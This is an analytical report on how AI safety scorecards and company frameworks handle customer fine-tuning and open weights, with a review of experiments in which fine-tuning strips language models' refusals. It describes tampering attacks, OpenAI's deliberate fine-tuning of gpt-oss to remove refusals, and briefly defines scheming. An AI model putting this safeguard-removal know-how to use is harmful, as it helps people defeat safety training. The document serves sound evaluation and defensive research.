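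OpenAI's own schedule is stricter. In July, a month after the institute's evidence closed, OpenAI also stopped accepting new fine-tuning jobs from existing customers who had not recently used a fine-tuned model. It will stop accepting them from everyone else eight days before GPT-4.1 shuts down in January 2027, so a version of that model fine-tuned on the last day would be usable for about a week. The institute gives an earlier date for GPT-4.1 nano, which is due to shut down in October 2026.

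For most customers, the shutdown of the models matters more than the end of new fine-tuning jobs. A business with a product built on a tuned GPT-4.1 model can keep using that model after it can no longer train new ones. But if the business can only access the model through OpenAI's servers, it can't move the model elsewhere when OpenAI shuts it down, so it will have to find another model and probably repeat the work.

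After the closure, OpenAI will have no hosted fine-tuning for the institute to describe. Its entry will cover a protected flagship and some open-weight models, much like xAI's today. The closure removes one way to weaken the refusals of OpenAI's closed models, but it also removes the safety tests that customers had to pass. Some of those customers may switch to an open-weight model, perhaps gpt-oss, and fine-tune it on their own machines or through a host. OpenAI would not see that work, and the index would not cover it unless the host were one of the nine developers.

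Meta's entry changed when the company withheld a model, and OpenAI's will change when the company ends a service. A safety scorecard can fairly reward both decisions, because they reduce the number of people who can fine-tune the companies' models. But neither company had to show that a model's safeguards would survive fine-tuning.

### How well the sources support the entries

The institute links each entry to a source, usually a page by the company that sells or releases the model. The source for the claim that Claude 3 Haiku has mitigations in place is a 2024 Amazon Web Services blog post about fine-tuning the model to improve its accuracy and quality. The source for Google is the company's guide to supervised tuning. In both 2025 editions, it was a page about the safety settings of Google's Gemini service, and the page's URL didn't mention tuning.

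A company's own page can be good evidence that a service exists and covers particular models, but it is weaker evidence that the safeguards work. The institute acknowledges that it can't verify individual claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful.

The institute can request more information from companies through a survey. For the July 2026 edition, the survey had 35 questions, including 16 about whistleblowing, but no section on fine-tuning. Five companies answered, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, the only three with an entry for hosted fine-tuning. The institute might have obtained useful answers by also asking, for instance, whether each company tests the tuned model before the customer can use it and how many fine-tuning jobs it rejected last year.

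The entries for the open-weight models have sourcing problems. The entry for DeepSeek's V4 links to the download page for R1, an older model, and the entry for Z.ai's GLM-5 links to GLM-4.6. The entry for Mistral Large 3 links to a Google search for the model's name, which could return different results for each reader. The entries may well be right, since all three companies are known for releasing weights, but readers can't confirm them from these links. The remark "No tamper-resistant safeguards" has the same sources. It probably means that staff found no claim of tamper resistance, not that anyone tested for it.

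The institute contradicts itself about Meta in the same report. It describes Meta's frontier weights as protected, but two pages later, in the privacy entry, it answers "Yes" to whether they are available for private hosting. That answer was correct in December 2025, when Meta's flagship was Llama 4 Maverick, and staff seem to have carried it over. A reviewer who noticed only the privacy entry would have thought that people could still download Meta's best model.

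Mistral's entry also omits Microsoft, which has offered fine-tuning of Ministral-3B and Mistral-Large-2411. Anthropic's entry includes fine-tuning that Amazon hosts, so the institute evidently counts services run by other companies and should have included Microsoft's. Leaving out Microsoft's screening and testing makes Mistral's models look less protected than they are on Microsoft's platform, although anyone can avoid those checks by downloading the weights.

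The entries for Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai don't mention hosted fine-tuning either. Under the rule on silence, that could mean the company doesn't offer it or that staff found nothing about it. The difference matters most for Alibaba Cloud, which is also a cloud provider and so has the servers to run such a service. If it does run one, the index leaves out the part of its business where it has the most control over fine-tuning.

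### From the evidence to a grade

Each of the seven experts graded only the domains that matched their knowledge. For each domain, they received a sheet with the evidence on every indicator and gave each company one letter grade. The institute averaged the experts' grades to get each company's domain score, then averaged the six domain scores to get its overall score.

The institute doesn't fix how much each piece of evidence counts within a domain. One reviewer might treat the release of a flagship model's weights as the most serious fact, while another might ignore it. The institute says this approach draws on the experts' judgement, but admits that it makes consistent grading harder. Because the institute also keeps individual grades confidential, outsiders can't tell whether, or how much, the evidence on fine-tuning counted.

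In December 2025, the grading scale for Current Harms did not mention fine-tuning or open weights. An A meant no meaningful safety failures and strong resilience to adversarial attacks, a D meant frequent failures and serious harms that were "poorly controlled", and an F meant widespread failures. Reviewers had to decide for themselves whether releasing a flagship model without tamper resistance was already a failure of control, or became one only after someone had used it to do harm.

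The reviewers' published comments suggest that protection against fine-tuning has become less prominent. The July 2025 summary of the domain singled out three companies for releasing weights. The July 2026 summary discusses benchmark results, lawsuits and other incidents, and military use, but not fine-tuning. Reviewers may still have considered fine-tuning without mentioning it in the summary.

The grades themselves don't follow the status of the flagship's weights.

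| Company | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Protected, B- | Protected, C+ | Protected, B- |
| OpenAI | Protected, B | Protected, C- | Protected, C |
| Google DeepMind | Protected, C+ | Protected, C | Protected, C |
| Meta | Open, D+ | Open, D+ | Protected, D- |
| xAI | Protected, D+ | Protected, F | Protected, F |
| Z.ai | Open, D | Open, D | Open, C- |
| DeepSeek | Open, D- | Open, D+ | Open, D- |
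| Alibaba Cloud | Not rated | Protected, D+ | Protected, C- |
| Mistral | Not rated | Not rated | Open, F |

In July 2026, xAI got an F for Current Harms despite having a protected flagship model, lower than the C- given to Z.ai, whose flagship is open. Reviewers criticised xAI because people had reportedly used its Grok model to produce sexual images of children and to "nudify" people, including minors. Those harms came from the model as xAI ran it, without any fine-tuning. It is reasonable for a domain about current harms to put them ahead of what someone might do with Z.ai's weights.

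DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral had nearly identical entries for fine-tuning, yet their grades ranged from C- to F. So a customer or regulator can learn almost nothing about fine-tuning from the domain grade. The evidence in the institute's appendix is more useful. It has gaps, but it names the models that people can download and many of those they can fine-tune on a company's servers.

### How much the indicator could change a score

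If reviewers gave all nine indicators in Current Harms the same weight, the fine-tuning indicator would account for 1/54 of the overall score (1/9 × 1/6), since the domain is one of six. The institute's scale runs from 0 for an F to 4.3 for an A+. A company that moved from F to A+ on this indicator, with everything else unchanged, would therefore gain about 0.08 points overall (4.3 ÷ 54).

That could have changed the July 2026 ranking only by moving Alibaba Cloud, at 0.87, above Z.ai, at 0.88. All other adjacent companies were at least 0.14 points apart. However, a smaller difference can change a letter grade. OpenAI's grade fell from C+ to C when its score dropped from 2.31 in December 2025 to 2.28 in July 2026.

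The effect on the Current Harms domain would be larger. Moving from F to A+ on one of its nine equally weighted indicators adds about 0.48 points to the domain score, and neighbouring grades are 0.3 or 0.4 points apart. A company could therefore go up one grade in the domain while its overall score barely changed.

The indicator's weight also depends on how many indicators are in its domain. In December 2025, when the domain had seven, the same improvement would have added about 0.10 points to the overall score. The institute then added two indicators, on major safety incidents and military use, which reduced the figure to 0.08 even though the fine-tuning indicator hadn't changed.

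A reviewer would have good reason to count the indicator more heavily than others in its domain when a company releases its flagship's weights, because the domain's benchmarks test each model only as its developer made it. On AIR-Bench, a Stanford benchmark that measures how often a model appropriately refuses harmful requests, Z.ai's GLM 5.1 scored 0.94, the highest of the eight models with results. That is a good result for people who use the model unchanged, but when a company publishes its weights, other people may be running versions that they have trained to refuse much less, and the benchmark does not test those versions.

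## What do AI Lab Watch and the ratings of safety frameworks ask?

AI Lab Watch and SaferAI rate how well companies prepare for catastrophic risks, such as a model that helps someone make a biological weapon. Neither has a category for fine-tuning, so fine-tuning can affect a company's score only as part of a broader category, such as preventing misuse.

### One person's scorecard

Zach Stein-Perlman launched AI Lab Watch in 2024 without funding or an organisation behind him. He listed things that AI companies could do to reduce extreme risks, then scored several companies on public evidence of what they were doing. He also sent the companies questions, but reports in *Questions for labs* that he got almost no replies at first. An Anthropic employee later sent corrections, and Anthropic's score rose from 45 to 48.

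On May 26, 2025, Stein-Perlman announced a replacement for the scorecard on its blog, *AI Lab Watch*. He wrote in *I made a new safety scorecard* that he had redone the content from scratch. The front page of AI Lab Watch (2025) gives these scores as of July 13, 2025.

| Category | Weight | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI | Meta | xAI | Microsoft | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
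| Risk assessment | 27% | 44% | 29% | 32% | 1% | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| Scheming risk prevention | 21% | 3% | 8% | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Boosting safety research | 14% | 68% | 56% | 37% | 28% | 0% | 15% | 8% |
| Misuse prevention | 12% | 12% | 4% | 5% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Preparation for extreme security | 12% | 3% | 5% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Sharing information on risks | 8% | 35% | 13% | 32% | 0% | 28% | 0% | 0% |
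| Planning | 6% | 14% | 26% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| **Weighted score** | | **27%** | **21%** | **17%** | **5%** | **3%** | **3%** | **1%** |

A model is scheming if it pretends to share its developer's aims while working against the safety measures. The bottom row is a weighted average, so most of Microsoft's 3% comes from safety research, a category worth 14% of the total, in which it scored 15%.

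Stein-Perlman weighted each item by how important he thought it was and how much the available evidence revealed. He says the weights and scores are largely judgement calls and endorses "the words more than the numbers". In the discussion under *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, a reader asked what a score of 37% would mean. A designer of the site defended the numbers as a way to find the parts worth reading, and Stein-Perlman thought a more cautious presentation would lose information.

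Anthropic has the highest score for misuse prevention, at 12%. It might have fully satisfied one small criterion or slightly satisfied several large ones. Readers can't tell from the percentage which it did, or whether fine-tuning affected the score.

### Preventing misuse through an API

Under "Misuse prevention", Stein-Perlman wants companies to prepare to prevent "catastrophic misuse for deployments via API" once their models are capable of enabling it. An API (application programming interface) lets a customer's software send requests to a model on a company's servers. Hosted fine-tuning usually runs through an API, so it falls under this category, but none of the seven category descriptions mentions fine-tuning.

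Microsoft's score suggests that ordinary fine-tuning safeguards earned little credit. Microsoft screens customers' training files and tests the tuned models before deployment, yet it scored 0% for misuse prevention. It may not have run all of these checks in July 2025. Even if it did, the checks cover harms such as hate and self-harm, and a training file about growing a dangerous virus might contain neither. Stein-Perlman could reasonably have decided that such checks did nothing to prevent a catastrophe.

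Misuse prevention has less than half the weight of risk assessment, perhaps because Stein-Perlman is unsure how much good it does. In *What AI companies should do*, Stein-Perlman (2024) recommended actions he considered cost-effective but was not confident about two. One was preventing misuse, because misuse "has positive second-order effects". He presumably meant that a small incident could persuade people to take larger risks seriously. He also considers misuse through an API much easier to prevent than the harm a future, more powerful model might do by pursuing its own aims.

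Another category, "Boosting safety research", could reward companies for allowing more fine-tuning. Stein-Perlman wants companies to give outside safety researchers "deep model access", which can include fine-tuning. Commenters on *Questions for labs* disagreed about how much this would cost. One thought access could be very expensive to provide because a company might not have a cheap method of fine-tuning ready for a new model. Another replied that a few thousand training examples are often enough to test what a model can do, so the computing cost would be small compared with that of a company's other work.

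A company that refused everyone fine-tuning access could therefore score well on misuse and badly on support for research. It could score well on both by giving access to a few vetted researchers, which would also let sceptical outsiders test whether its safeguards work.

### The 2024 criteria on deployment

In the original scorecard, the nearest category was "deployment". Its first criterion was that a company should "deploy its most powerful models privately or release via API or similar". A company that preferred publishing weights could instead name a risk-assessment result that would make it stop publishing them. The category also required specific safeguards, including enforcement of the company's rules and "know your customer" checks, which verify customers' identities.

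These requirements affect who can fine-tune a model, but a company could meet them all and still train its model on any file a verified customer uploaded.

Commenters objected to the category soon after the launch. One thought that it in effect penalized labs for publishing weights, and that the label should make this obvious. The commenter added that publishing weights was not clearly bad at the time, and that Meta had held back many of its image and video models because of deepfakes, so it was already weighing risks against benefits.

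Another commenter, who had given Stein-Perlman feedback on the project, at first thought this objection was wrong but then agreed with it. A company with a good policy on when to stop releasing weights could meet the opening condition but would still lose points on the rest, because a developer can't consistently check identities or enforce rules once anyone can download the model. The commenter doubted that these safeguards were worthwhile for the models of the time, which posed little risk, and thought it would be fairer to give credit for a credible plan to introduce them when models became powerful. On this view, releasing a model like Meta's Llama 3 70B could be a good decision as part of a sound overall policy.

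Stein-Perlman agreed that the criteria were flawed. He said a company should be able to meet the criterion on identity checks by showing that it was ready to introduce them and naming a reasonable threshold for doing so. He admitted that his site contradicted this by stating that some criteria required private weights. He also agreed that the deployment criteria mostly didn't suit companies behind the frontier. But he had put little effort into clarifying such points because he didn't think they would change any company's score.

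Giving credit for plans works less well for fine-tuning, though, because a company can't always add safeguards later. It can add identity checks to its API on the day it decides that a model has become dangerous, but not to weights it published a year earlier, even if someone has since found a cheap way to make that model much more harmful. A company therefore has to carry out its plan for open weights before release, for instance by having experts fine-tune the model for harmful purposes and measure what it can then do.

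Credit for plans has another weakness, which the second commenter acknowledged: a company can earn it by promising something it never does.

The 2025 wording is closer to what the critics wanted. Stein-Perlman now wants companies to "prepare", and only for models capable of catastrophic harm. The description of misuse prevention also covers only APIs, not downloaded weights. Meta and DeepSeek both published their flagships' weights and scored 0% in this category, but xAI also scored 0% without publishing its flagship's weights.

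### Stein-Perlman's advice on fine-tuning

Stein-Perlman gave more specific advice about fine-tuning in a separate post, *Staged release*. The term goes back to 2019, when OpenAI released GPT-2 over nine months, starting with a less powerful version to notice problems before releasing the full model. For closed models today, it loosely means giving access to a few people before everyone else.

He tentatively suggested that companies launch a closed model without fine-tuning if it might be noticeably better for some kinds of misuse than anything already released, then use the early period to find and fix problems. Alternatively, a company could at first offer fine-tuning only to trusted users, or to so few others that it could watch them closely. Google seems to have followed roughly this order with Gemini 2.5 Pro, adding fine-tuning after launch, between two editions of the AI Safety Index,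 although it may just have needed the time to build the service.

Stein-Perlman thought this less important than most of his other requests, and unnecessary for a company that did everything else well, though he didn't believe any company was doing everything else very well. "Everything else" included monitoring "fine-tuning data for jailbreaks and misuse", so he was considering data screening as well as limits on access.

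The advice has become more relevant as companies' arguments for safety have changed. A company can argue that its model lacks the knowledge to help with a biological weapon. In that case, a customer who fine-tunes away the model's refusals gains little, unless the training also adds the missing knowledge. By 2025 some companies were relying instead on their safeguards, which Stein-Perlman calls "load-bearing". If only refusals and filters stop a model from providing serious help, fine-tuning away the refusals leaves only the filters to prevent it.

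*AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* describes some companies' measures against misuse through an API as adequate if enabled, but says it is unclear whether they are always in use. It describes other companies' measures as opaque and dubious. Fine-tuned models would be a sensible place to look for gaps, since a company may not run the same filters on a customer's version as on its own.

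### How SaferAI scores a safety framework

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), written for SaferAI, scores 12 companies' safety frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The AI Safety Index also draws on SaferAI's indicators.

For each criterion, the researchers quote what the framework promises, explain how far the promise satisfies the criterion, give a percentage score, and suggest improvements. They did this 780 times, once for each company on each criterion, and combined the scores using weights. Anthropic came first with 34% and Cohere, a Canadian developer, came last with 8%. The median was 18%.

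The criteria fall into four parts: risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and risk governance. The parts seem to count equally. An imaginary company that matched the best score on every criterion would get 47%, 28%, 54% and 75% on the four parts and 51% overall, which is the simple average of the four.

In the summary of their standard, Stelling and colleagues list fine-tuning, filters and usage monitoring as examples of safeguards against misuse. They mean fine-tuning by the developer, which can teach a model to refuse dangerous requests. The summary doesn't mention fine-tuning by customers.

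A framework that dealt with customers' fine-tuning could still satisfy some of the broader requirements. Under these, companies should model how a danger could lead to harm, and one path runs through a customer who trains away a model's refusals. Companies should also keep checking that their safeguards work, because attackers may find new methods, such as an easier way to remove refusals, even if the model stays the same. Protection against theft matters too, since a thief could fine-tune stolen weights without supervision.

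The most useful requirement for fine-tuning is probably that when a measured risk reaches a set level, the control on it must reach a set level too. For example, a company with a fine-tuning service could have its own experts remove a model's refusals and measure how well the model then performs on dangerous biology tasks. If the model passed a certain score, the company would have to show in a test that its service blocked nearly all harmful fine-tuning jobs, or keep the service closed for that model. Stelling and colleagues want companies to explain why meeting each control requirement keeps the remaining risk acceptable, and to commit to pausing development or deployment when they can't meet one.

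Most companies' actual frameworks use vague phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for significant actions, and they tend to promise to develop safeguards rather than specify them. For example, "We will consider appropriate controls on fine-tuning" would commit a company to almost nothing, whereas someone could check whether it kept a promise to "test every tuned model before the customer can use it."

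Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they assess whether a commitment is present, not how good it is, so a promise to test every fine-tuned model might earn credit even if the test was easy to pass. They also acknowledge that a company's practice may differ from its documents.

A framework's exact wording also has legal consequences. Under California's SB 53, a large developer can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what would count as a violation. This rule would be hard to apply to a developer that neglected customers' fine-tuning but had promised nothing about it.

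### What the frameworks have in common

METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, compares the frameworks without scoring them. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) covers 12 companies' policies as of December 2025 and identifies nine common elements. Fine-tuning is relevant to at least four of the nine, though it is not an element itself.

| Element in METR's comparison | Policies that include it | Relevance to fine-tuning |
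|---|---|---|
| Deployment mitigations | 12 | Could include limits on who can fine-tune a model and checks on their data |
| Security of model weights | 11 | Stops thieves from fine-tuning a stolen model |
| Timing and frequency of evaluations | 9 | Repeated tests could take account of new fine-tuning methods |
| Full capability elicitation | 7 | Could show what a model can do once it stops refusing |

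All 12 policies include deployment mitigations, which METR defines as measures on access or on the model that prevent unauthorised use of dangerous capabilities. This definition covers every safeguard on a fine-tuning service, but a company could also meet it with a filter on its chatbot and no plan for fine-tuning.

Capability elicitation, which means testing a model in a way that doesn't underestimate its abilities, may be the most important element for fine-tuning. In a simple test, a model that refuses a dangerous question is marked wrong, even if it could have answered correctly. A tester who counted the refusal as inability would rate the model safer than it would be after a customer fine-tuned it to stop refusing.

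In Microsoft's framework, the lowest level of the scale for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons includes a model that "does not respond to queries" about developing such attacks. A model might not respond because it lacks the knowledge or because its developer trained it to refuse. Fine-tuning could quickly remove the trained refusals, so the two kinds of model shouldn't get the same rating. METR lists Microsoft among the seven companies whose policies address elicitation, so Microsoft may well separate the two cases in its tests.

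Google DeepMind avoids the ambiguity by defining its thresholds as the levels at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm "absent mitigation measures". OpenAI has also reported results for versions of its models before it added safety measures. For example, it found that such versions of its deep research system were close to giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats. These results are more relevant to fine-tuning than tests of the finished chatbot, because they show roughly what someone could get by removing the refusals. They could still underestimate what a fine-tuned model can do if a customer's training data taught it something new.

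According to METR, five companies have policies with no commitment on elicitation. They are Cohere, xAI, Nvidia, the Korean internet company Naver, and Magic, a startup that builds coding models. These companies may test their models thoroughly anyway, but their policies don't commit them to checking what a model could do if it didn't refuse.

The count for weight security can also mislead. Meta is among the 11 companies whose policies include it, although at the time anyone could download the weights of its flagship model. Companies promise stronger security as a model approaches a dangerous level of capability, so Meta could publish the weights of a model below that level and still follow its policy. The policy's effect therefore depends largely on how Meta measures a model's capability before release, and whether it accounts for what fine-tuning could add.

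A policy may also cover only the company's own models. Amazon commits to safeguards when "an Amazon frontier model" crosses one of its thresholds. That commitment doesn't cover Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, which Amazon lets customers fine-tune on Bedrock.

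## Does a good score show that safeguards survive fine-tuning?

A company can score well in any of these ratings without showing that its safeguards survive fine-tuning. Readers who treat a good score as evidence that they do must assume that hosted fine-tuning leaves a model's core safeguards intact, and that a developer's documents show whether its open-weight models resist tampering. Experiments published in 2025 and 2026 cast doubt on both assumptions.

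### How ordinary fine-tuning changes refusals

A clinic might fine-tune a model to talk to patients as a doctor would. *SafeTune* (2026) describes fine-tuning Llama-3.2-3B, a small open-weight model from Meta, on 8,000 consultations between patients and doctors. After fine-tuning, the model answered medical exam questions about as well as before. But it refused far fewer of the harmful requests in HarmBench, a common safety test, and began to answer questions such as how to make illegal substances.

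*JMedEthicBench* (2026), a test of medical safety in Japanese conversations, found that two medical models each scored lower than the Qwen3 model they were fine-tuned from. In *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026), medical fine-tuning was associated with worse safety in Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe but better safety in UltraMedical, so it doesn't always make a model less safe.

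Fine-tuning also weakens safeguards outside medicine. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) trained two small models on general questions and answers that contained nothing about safety. In every case, the models then complied with more of the 440 unsafe requests in the test. When the researchers trained one model on its own answers to the same questions, its compliance rose much less, which suggests that new content in the training data causes most of the harm.

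Chance also affected the results. Copies of Llama-3.2-1B that differed only in the random seed, which controls chance elements of training, complied with 73% to 82% of the requests. These high figures call for some caution because the paper describes its models as instruction-tuned but links to versions without "Instruct" in their names, which usually means that the developer hasn't yet trained them to refuse.

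A later study from the same institution, the National Research Council Canada, found milder effects. Vishnubhotla and colleagues fine-tuned four models with several settings, kept the version that did best at its task, as a customer probably would, and gave it 1,840 unsafe requests. For the maths and science tasks, the share of harmful answers rose by less than two percentage points in four of eight cases and fell in the other four.

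| Source | Model | Training data | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *SafeTune* | Llama-3.2-3B | Medical consultations | Harmful requests refused | 87.0% | 57.5% |
| *JMedEthicBench* | Qwen3-8B | Medical data | Safety score (higher is safer) | 5.60 | 4.50 |
| *JMedEthicBench* | Qwen3-32B | Medical data | Safety score (higher is safer) | 6.40 | 4.85 |
| Vishnubhotla and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | School maths | Harmful answers | 5.1% | 6.9% |
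| Vishnubhotla and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | School maths | Harmful answers | 27.0% | 8.5% |
| Vishnubhotla and colleagues | Llama-3.2-1B | Yes/no reading questions | Harmful answers | 9.4% | 17.1% |

The same maths problems made one model slightly less safe and another much safer. Researchers can also disagree about a single model. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports a "substantial" loss of safety in Llama-3.1-8B after training on the same set of maths problems for which Vishnubhotla and colleagues measured a rise of under two points. The difference may come from the training settings, the unsafe requests chosen or the program that judges the answers, all of which vary between studies. Vishnubhotla and colleagues also found that fine-tuning made that model safer on one benchmark and less safe on another.

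Fine-tuning a model for a narrow output format can also make its safety score misleading. After training on multiple-choice questions, Qwen3-4B often answered unsafe requests with a single letter, and the automatic judge marked many of these meaningless replies as unsafe. A model like CoStar's, trained to produce home searches, might give similarly odd replies. A host that tested such a model with a standard safety benchmark could reject it even if it were harmless, or approve it without learning much about it.

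The Future of Life Institute's claim that hosted fine-tuning "preserves core safety guardrails" is therefore too strong if those guardrails include the model's own refusals. Some models lose many of their refusals and others lose none, and neither the customer's good intentions nor the subject of the data reliably predicts which will happen.

### What a host's checks can add

Those experiments on open-weight models tested the tuned model by itself. A host can also filter the model's answers, but a filter that works as well as before can still let more harmful answers through, because the tuned model produces more of them.

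Suppose a filter blocks 90% of harmful answers, and the medical Llama model gives a harmful answer whenever it doesn't refuse a HarmBench request. Before fine-tuning, 1.3% of the requests would produce a harmful answer that gets past the filter (13% × 0.1). Afterwards, about 4.3% would (42.5% × 0.1). Users would receive more than three times as many harmful answers, even though the filter stayed on throughout.

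Fraser and colleagues came close to measuring the combined effect when they fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's service. On average, the tuned versions complied with fewer unsafe requests than the original model, whereas the open-weight models had complied with more after tuning. According to the log of one job, OpenAI spent about 13 minutes checking the finished model against its usage policies before enabling it. OpenAI also warned the researchers that it had flagged their account for political campaigning, almost certainly because the safety test included requests for political propaganda.

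This is good evidence that OpenAI's safeguards had some effect in mid-2025. It doesn't show which safeguard worked, because the researchers couldn't see whether OpenAI had altered the training, filtered the answers or done both. The tuned models also weren't safer in every respect. When they complied with requests for hate speech, they sometimes produced abuse worse than anything the researchers saw from the original model, including a threat to kill someone for voting.

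OpenAI is now closing that service, and the Future of Life Institute's evidence on Anthropic's and Google's models includes no comparable measurement.

A host can also try to repair a model after fine-tuning. One method, SafeLoRA, compares the model's weights before and after its developer trained it to follow instructions and behave safely, and treats the difference as the direction of safety. If the customer's fine-tuning moves the weights too far from that direction, SafeLoRA adjusts the change to fit it. In tests by Vishnubhotla and colleagues, SafeLoRA cut the share of harmful answers from Llama-3.1-8B after maths training from 6.9% to 3.2%, with almost no loss of accuracy. But for Qwen3-8B after science training, the most accurate repaired version was less accurate than the unrepaired one and gave more harmful answers (9.7% against 5.7%).

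A repair's effect depends on its strength as well as its method. In *SafeTune*, a light version of another repair raised the medical model's refusals from 57.5% to 72.0% in about three seconds. In a separate run, the same repair at full strength left the model refusing only 13.5% of harmful requests and ruined its medical performance. With either version, a host could truthfully tell a rater that it repairs every tuned model.

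### Measuring tamper resistance

None of these checks protects a model whose weights people have downloaded. Its safeguards have to be in the weights, and researchers measure how well they last by trying to remove them through fine-tuning.

A tester first records how the model responds to harmful requests and how it scores on a test of general ability. The tester then trains the model further in steps, each of which adjusts the weights slightly after a small batch of examples. Afterwards, the tester repeats both measurements. A safeguard is more resistant if it withstands more steps, or if removing it forces an attacker to give up more of the model's general ability. That loss matters because a model that agrees to everything but can no longer reason is of little use to a criminal. Testers also check whether the safeguard makes the model less useful before any attack, since that would affect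 customers.

In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) turned this into a standard test and applied it to 21 open-weight models. They scored answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1 by how fully, specifically and convincingly the model complied. They tried nine kinds of tampering on each model, most of them forms of fine-tuning, and ran 40 trials with different settings for each kind. They kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's score on a general knowledge and reasoning test by no more than 10%. Every model had at least one harmfulness score above 0.74, including five to which other researchers had added special defences.

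Trying many settings is important because a defence can look strong if its designers test it only against the training they expected. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) presented an early defence and tested it against dozens of attacks, usually of 500 fine-tuning steps. The defence resisted many of them, but the paper acknowledges that protection varied with the fine-tuning method and with some settings unlike those used to build the defence. According to a review cited by Hossain and colleagues, papers on defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps, but in tests by other people the best defences resisted several hundred.

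Several hundred steps is not much for an ordinary fine-tuning job. The OpenAI job that Fraser and colleagues ran cost less than $40 and had 14,624 examples in batches of 32, so five passes through the data took about 2,285 steps. Step counts from different experiments aren't strictly comparable, since batch sizes and other settings differ.

The Future of Life Institute's remark "No tamper-resistant safeguards" is untested but probably right, because Hossain and colleagues found no model that withstood their whole set of attacks. They tested mainly small models, so the result doesn't directly cover a flagship such as DeepSeek's V4. Still, a rater who finds no mention of tamper resistance can fairly assume there is little, and a developer that claims it should have to produce test results.

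### A defence that lasted longer

The most promising results come from keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model in the first place. A model that refuses to share such knowledge still has it, so a little training can get the model to share it, but an attacker has to teach the material to a model that never learned it.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. They focused on biology that could help someone make a weapon. Their stricter filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a warning list, about 8% of the main training data. A gentler version used a second program to check some of the flagged documents and keep the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

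They then trained the filtered models on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed. The models substantially resisted this training for up to 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as the existing defences the researchers compared. Training on ordinary Wikipedia text did not increase the filtered models' knowledge of the dangerous biology, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a defence that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful material.

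The protection from filtering has limits. A filtered model could still make good use of a supplied passage containing the answer, so a search tool might provide the knowledge that filtering removed. Adding circuit breaking helped with this, but no combination of defences withstood further training and supplied passages together. The tests also used multiple-choice and similar questions about biology as a stand-in for the ability to make a weapon. Filtering suits rare technical knowledge better than something like insults, which a model could hardly avoid learning from ordinary text.

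A rater couldn't predict these results from a developer's statement that it "filters its training data". OpenAI also filtered hazardous biology from the training data of its open-weight gpt-oss models and cut several biology data sets by about half. When its researchers compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, which hadn't had that cut, they found no clear effect on biological ability. The comparison was less controlled than the one in *Deep Ignorance*, but brief descriptions of the two filtering efforts could look the same to a rater. O'Brien and colleagues noted that several leading developers had mentioned such filtering, but none had said precisely what they removed, how much, or how they judged the result.

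### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

The gpt-oss comparison comes from *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), a study that could serve as a model for disclosure. Before releasing the weights in August 2025, OpenAI's researchers fine-tuned gpt-oss to be as dangerous as they could make it. They explain that developers of open-weight models had usually reported how often the released version refused unsafe requests, although a determined attacker would modify that version.

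The researchers imagined an attacker with technical skill, specialist data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. Further training reduced the model's refusals to nearly zero while preserving its general ability. On one set of questions about making biological threats, the original model scored 0 because it refused to answer, while the altered model scored above the human expert baseline of 20%.

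The refusals in gpt-oss did not survive fine-tuning, and OpenAI based its case for release on what the model could do without them. It compared the fine-tuned model with o3, a closed model it had already judged to be below "High" capability, the level at which a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats or greatly increase the risk from cyberattacks. In biology, the fine-tuned model was slightly better than o3 on one of OpenAI's own tests and worse on the others. In tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, it did about as well as o3 and better than DeepSeek's R1. In cybersecurity, no version of gpt-oss beat o3.

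OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) adds that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and agreed that the altered model didn't reach that level. It also reports that another open-weight model already did about as well as gpt-oss on most biology tests, so the release added little to what attackers could get elsewhere.

Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data was fairly small, their tools were simple, and they didn't try to teach the model the biology that OpenAI had filtered out. They also acknowledge testing a near-final version of the model instead of the exact one OpenAI released. They warn against relying only on comparisons with existing models, because small increases in risk from successive releases could add up to a large one.

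OpenAI evaluated its own product, and outsiders can't repeat the attack exactly because the company sensibly withheld the altered weights and most of the method. Even so, the study gives a rater far more information than a statement that safeguards exist. It describes the attacker and the budget, compares the model before and after the attack, and states what the test could have missed.

A transparency index could give full credit for publishing all this, while a safety scorecard could credit the assessment and still record that the refusals disappeared. The AI Safety Index's July 2026 entry on fine-tuning mentions only that OpenAI's open models "support custom safety policies", which is less than OpenAI's own paper had disclosed about fine-tuning almost a year earlier.

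### Claims and results

A score built from documents can show that a company claims to use a safeguard, but not that the safeguard works, or that it works on the particular model a customer has fine-tuned. The public claim still has some value because it gives customers something to rely on and researchers something to test.

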